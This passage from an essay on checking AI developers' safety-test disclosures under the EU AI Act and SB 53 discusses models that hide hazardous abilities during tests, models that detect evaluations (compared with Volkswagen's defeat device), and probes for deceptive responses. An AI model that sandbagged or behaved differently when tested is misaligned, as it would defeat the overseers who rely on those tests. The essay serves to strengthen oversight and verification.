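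Confidential reports to the European Commission do not help a hospital choose a model or an insurer price the risk. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Governments without such an agreement have to rely on published summaries or run their own tests.

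Secrecy also conflicts with one of the main arguments for disclosure laws. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi et al. hope that California's law will produce evidence to guide federal policy and other governments. Other governments can learn little about how to run a good test if the details stay confidential.

### Who can check which claim

The table assumes that the public reader has only the short summary the laws require. The regulator has a Model Report under the EU Code, the auditor can read the test logs, and the employee worked on the test.

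| Developer's claim | Reader of the public summary | Regulator with the report | Regulator with model access | Auditor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested the version that we released" | No | Partly, by comparing the versions listed | Partly, by testing the released version | Yes, from version records | Yes |
| "The model had ten attempts at each task" | No | Partly, from the developer's description | Partly, by seeing what ten attempts produce | Yes, from the logs | Yes |
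| "We drew out the model's full ability" | No | Partly, by judging the methods described | Can refute it with better methods, but can't prove it | Partly, by examining the methods and effort | Partly, by knowing what the team didn't try |
| "We counted every task" | No | Only if the report or samples reveal a gap | No | Yes, if the original list survives | Yes |
| "These transcripts are typical" | No | Partly, by requesting more samples | Partly, by producing new transcripts | Yes, by drawing a sample from the logs | Yes, if she has read the others |

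Access to the model helps most with judging elicitation and least with finding exclusions, while the reverse is true of an auditor. An employee can check most of the claims but may be reluctant to speak, and the law protects her only in some situations.

Public readers can't check any of the claims, even though only the transcripts and some elicitation methods are likely to contain hazardous material. A developer could safely publish the model version, the number of attempts, how many tasks it started with, and how many it counted. Readers still couldn't confirm these figures, but they could calculate the uncertainty. Precise figures are also easier for someone with inside knowledge to contradict. For example, a contractor who had sold the developer a set of 58 tasks might notice that the developer reported only 50.

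### What test results can't establish

In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want assurance about properties that behavioural tests can't verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Even an official with every log faces this problem. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is too weak to support it, though a fragile claim may still be true. They want claims that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive to be supported by evidence from inside the model as well as by behavioural tests.

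When a model fails a test for a hazardous ability, the chance that it is hiding the ability can go up. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that the model lacks the ability, a 30% chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 10% chance that it has the ability and will hide it. If the model then fails every task, that rules out the 30% possibility, so the chance that it is hiding the ability rises from 10% to 14% (10/70). Repeating the test wouldn't help, because a model that hides the ability would fail again, just like one that lacks it.

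But the same calculation shows that behavioural tests can still be very informative. The test lowered the chance that the model had the ability from 40% to 14%. If the testers then fine-tune the model in a way that exposes hidden abilities half the time, and it still fails, the chance falls to about 8% (5/65). Officials can make this kind of estimate only if they know how hard the testers tried, so the limits of behavioural evidence are a good reason to record in detail how the tests were run.

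Internal evidence also has limits. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If ten of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

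Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence might be as fragile as behavioural evidence. They therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. If independent testers can't reproduce the results, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

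Their survey of laws is less reliable than their main argument. They compare 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments but acknowledge checking only four against the primary text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they write that it dropped the "civil-penalty apparatus" of its predecessor, SB 1047, without mentioning that SB 53 has its own civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Readers can spot this omission because both the paper and the act are public.

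SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. A developer that claimed to have proved this would be claiming more than the law requires and more than the evidence supports.

The paper's argument mostly supports confidential access over public checking. Someone looking for a hidden objective needs the model's weights or internal activity, which many leading developers keep secret for commercial and security reasons. The Commission can now demand access to the weights, which goes beyond the voluntary access of 2024 and 2025 on which Seth and Sankarapu base their ratings. The public has no substitute for this power.

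### Antidepressant trials in a regulator's files

In medicine, a regulator had the full record while the public saw only part of it. A company seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all its studies of safety and effectiveness. The science journalist Sharon Begley explained in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* that no law required anyone to publish them.

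*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The trials involved 12,564 patients. The table combines Begley's figures with those from *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published* (Drug Store News).

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
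|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparently positive results, or 94%. In the FDA's files, only 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, were positive.

Confidential access gave the FDA the evidence for its own decisions, but doctors still had to choose between drugs and weigh side effects using a misleading selection of published trials. Turner and colleagues could measure the problem only because they obtained the regulator's reviews. SB 53 exempts its internal-use summaries from the Public Records Act, which could prevent a similar study.

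The comparison with AI is imperfect. The FDA received every study, while the AI Office receives only the results the developer considers relevant, so even a researcher with all the AI Office's files might have an incomplete record. The FDA also decides whether a drug can go on sale, but the AI Office doesn't approve models before release.

Antidepressant trials are easier to compare than AI safety tests, which have no common measure of success, because the trials measure whether patients improve more on the drug than on a placebo. Publishing a failed drug trial also doesn't help anyone build a weapon, while publishing the details of an AI safety test could. The precedent is therefore a strong argument for disclosing that each test took place and its overall result, but a weak one for publishing the tasks and transcripts.

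### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen case, outsiders found a problem that official tests had missed. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Their report came out in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

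Volkswagen's cars passed the official laboratory test because their software detected it and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by testing the cars under different conditions, without seeing the company's software or files. A regulator that always gives AI models the same test could be similarly misled, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

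The researchers could show that emissions were too high, but regulators had to find out why. California and federal officials questioned Volkswagen and ran more tests for over a year before the company admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. The case is a good argument for both public tests and officials with legal powers.

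AI models are harder for outsiders to test than Volkswagen's cars were. Anyone could rent the same car that customers drove, and researchers had instruments that measured the pollutant directly and a legal limit to compare it with. The public version of an AI model usually refuses hazardous requests, which makes it difficult to measure what the model is able to do. AI developers also choose their own thresholds, and experts disagree about how to test whether a model has reached them. A company can change an online model overnight, so an outside tester may be unable to repeat last week's result.

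Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised the test, but an AI model could learn during training to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A search for incriminating emails might then find nothing.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

Several methods could keep hazardous material confidential while giving outsiders more reason to trust a developer's result than disclosure to officials alone would.

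#### Test plans filed in advance

Before a test, a developer could file a plan that specifies the model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the rules for exclusions and the limit. It could publish these details without revealing the tasks. If the invented developer had announced a test with 58 tasks and then reported a score on 50, anyone could have seen that eight were missing.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest that the tester or another independent body should set minimum standards in advance, which the developer could make stricter but not weaker. This would stop the developer from choosing a convenient threshold.

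A filed plan proves that the developer wrote down its rules before a certain date, but not that the tasks are good or that the developer hadn't already run the test in secret and written the plan to suit the result. Testers may also have good reasons to depart from a plan, for instance if a model does something unexpected, but they would need to record and explain the change.

#### Cryptographic commitments

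A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer puts the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. With m for the file, r for a long random number and H for the hash function, the published string is

c = H(r, m)

Anyone who later receives r and m can repeat the calculation. If the developer has changed even one character, the strings won't match. The random number prevents an outsider from testing "0%", "1%" and so on until one of them produces the published string.

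The hypothetical developer could commit separately to the record of each of the 58 tasks and let the AI Office choose which ones to open. Officials would then not have to trust the developer to draw the samples at random. Opening 20 records instead of five would raise their chance of seeing at least one of the eight crashed runs from 54% to 97%.

This method proves that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true or complete. A developer could delete the eight tasks before committing, or commit to several versions and later reveal only the most flattering one. A public register of all the developer's commitments would make the second trick easier to detect.

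#### Published transcript samples

A transcript may show readers things they can't learn from a score, such as that the model refused to answer, its tools stopped working or the tester's instructions were unclear. Developers could publish sample transcripts from similar but harmless tasks, remove dangerous details from transcripts of hazardous tasks or release questions they no longer use.

Small samples can reveal a problem but are poor evidence that there isn't one. If a reader sees five transcripts drawn at random from 50, and none has a certain fault, as many as 21 of the 50 could still have it by the usual 5% cut-off, because a clean sample would then occur 5.6% of the time. The reader can conclude even less if the developer chose the five. Removing dangerous passages may also remove the evidence needed to judge whether the model's answer was correct.

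#### Public opinions on confidential evidence

An auditor can read confidential records and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues point out that many other industries already use independent auditors this way. For example, an auditor might state that it selected 20 test records itself, compared them with the published figures and found no undisclosed exclusions. Customers and governments outside the EU could use that conclusion without seeing any hazardous answers.

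The reader still has to trust the auditor's competence and independence. Readers may also expect auditors to verify more than they can, a problem accountants call the audit expectation gap. For example, customers might take an auditor's opinion that a developer followed its own framework as a guarantee that the model is safe. To prevent such misunderstandings, Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

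#### Tests in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, designed to keep the data secret even from whoever operates the machine, and produce a signed statement that identifies the program. A tester could therefore supply confidential tasks and a developer confidential weights without either seeing the other's material. The signed statement could confirm that a particular model file was run ten times on each of 50 particular tasks, and report how many it solved.

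Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which an independent tester would use such hardware to repeat the developer's internal tests within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip. The tester would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind in its report under the AI Act.

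They think probes and smaller-scale versions of their other tests are already possible in this hardware for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Current systems are too slow or costly for models above 405 billion parameters, and some of the most capable models may well be too large.

A signed statement also can't show that the tasks were suitable or that the tester tried hard enough. It doesn't prove that customers receive the same model, unless the developer's ordinary servers produce similar statements. The method depends on the security of the hardware.

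#### Combining the designs

The EU Code and SB 53 don't require filed test plans or cryptographic commitments, but a developer could adopt both voluntarily. The invented developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before the test, it publishes a plan for 58 tasks, ten attempts at each, the release version of the model and a limit of 20%. It also publishes a commitment to the tasks.
2. After the test, it commits to the records of all 58 tasks. It publishes the score, the number of exclusions and the reason for each.
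3. The AI Office chooses 20 records at random, and an auditor compares them with the published figures.
4. The auditor publishes its opinion, while the hazardous tasks and answers remain confidential.

Everyone could then see that eight tasks were missing and calculate the uncertainty in the score. To hide the exclusions, the developer would have to invent test records, and the employees who ran the test would probably know. But the public wouldn't learn about a separate test, with a score of 30%, because the developer had never filed a plan for it. The law would have to require a plan for every hazard test, and someone would still have to notice if the developer broke the rule.
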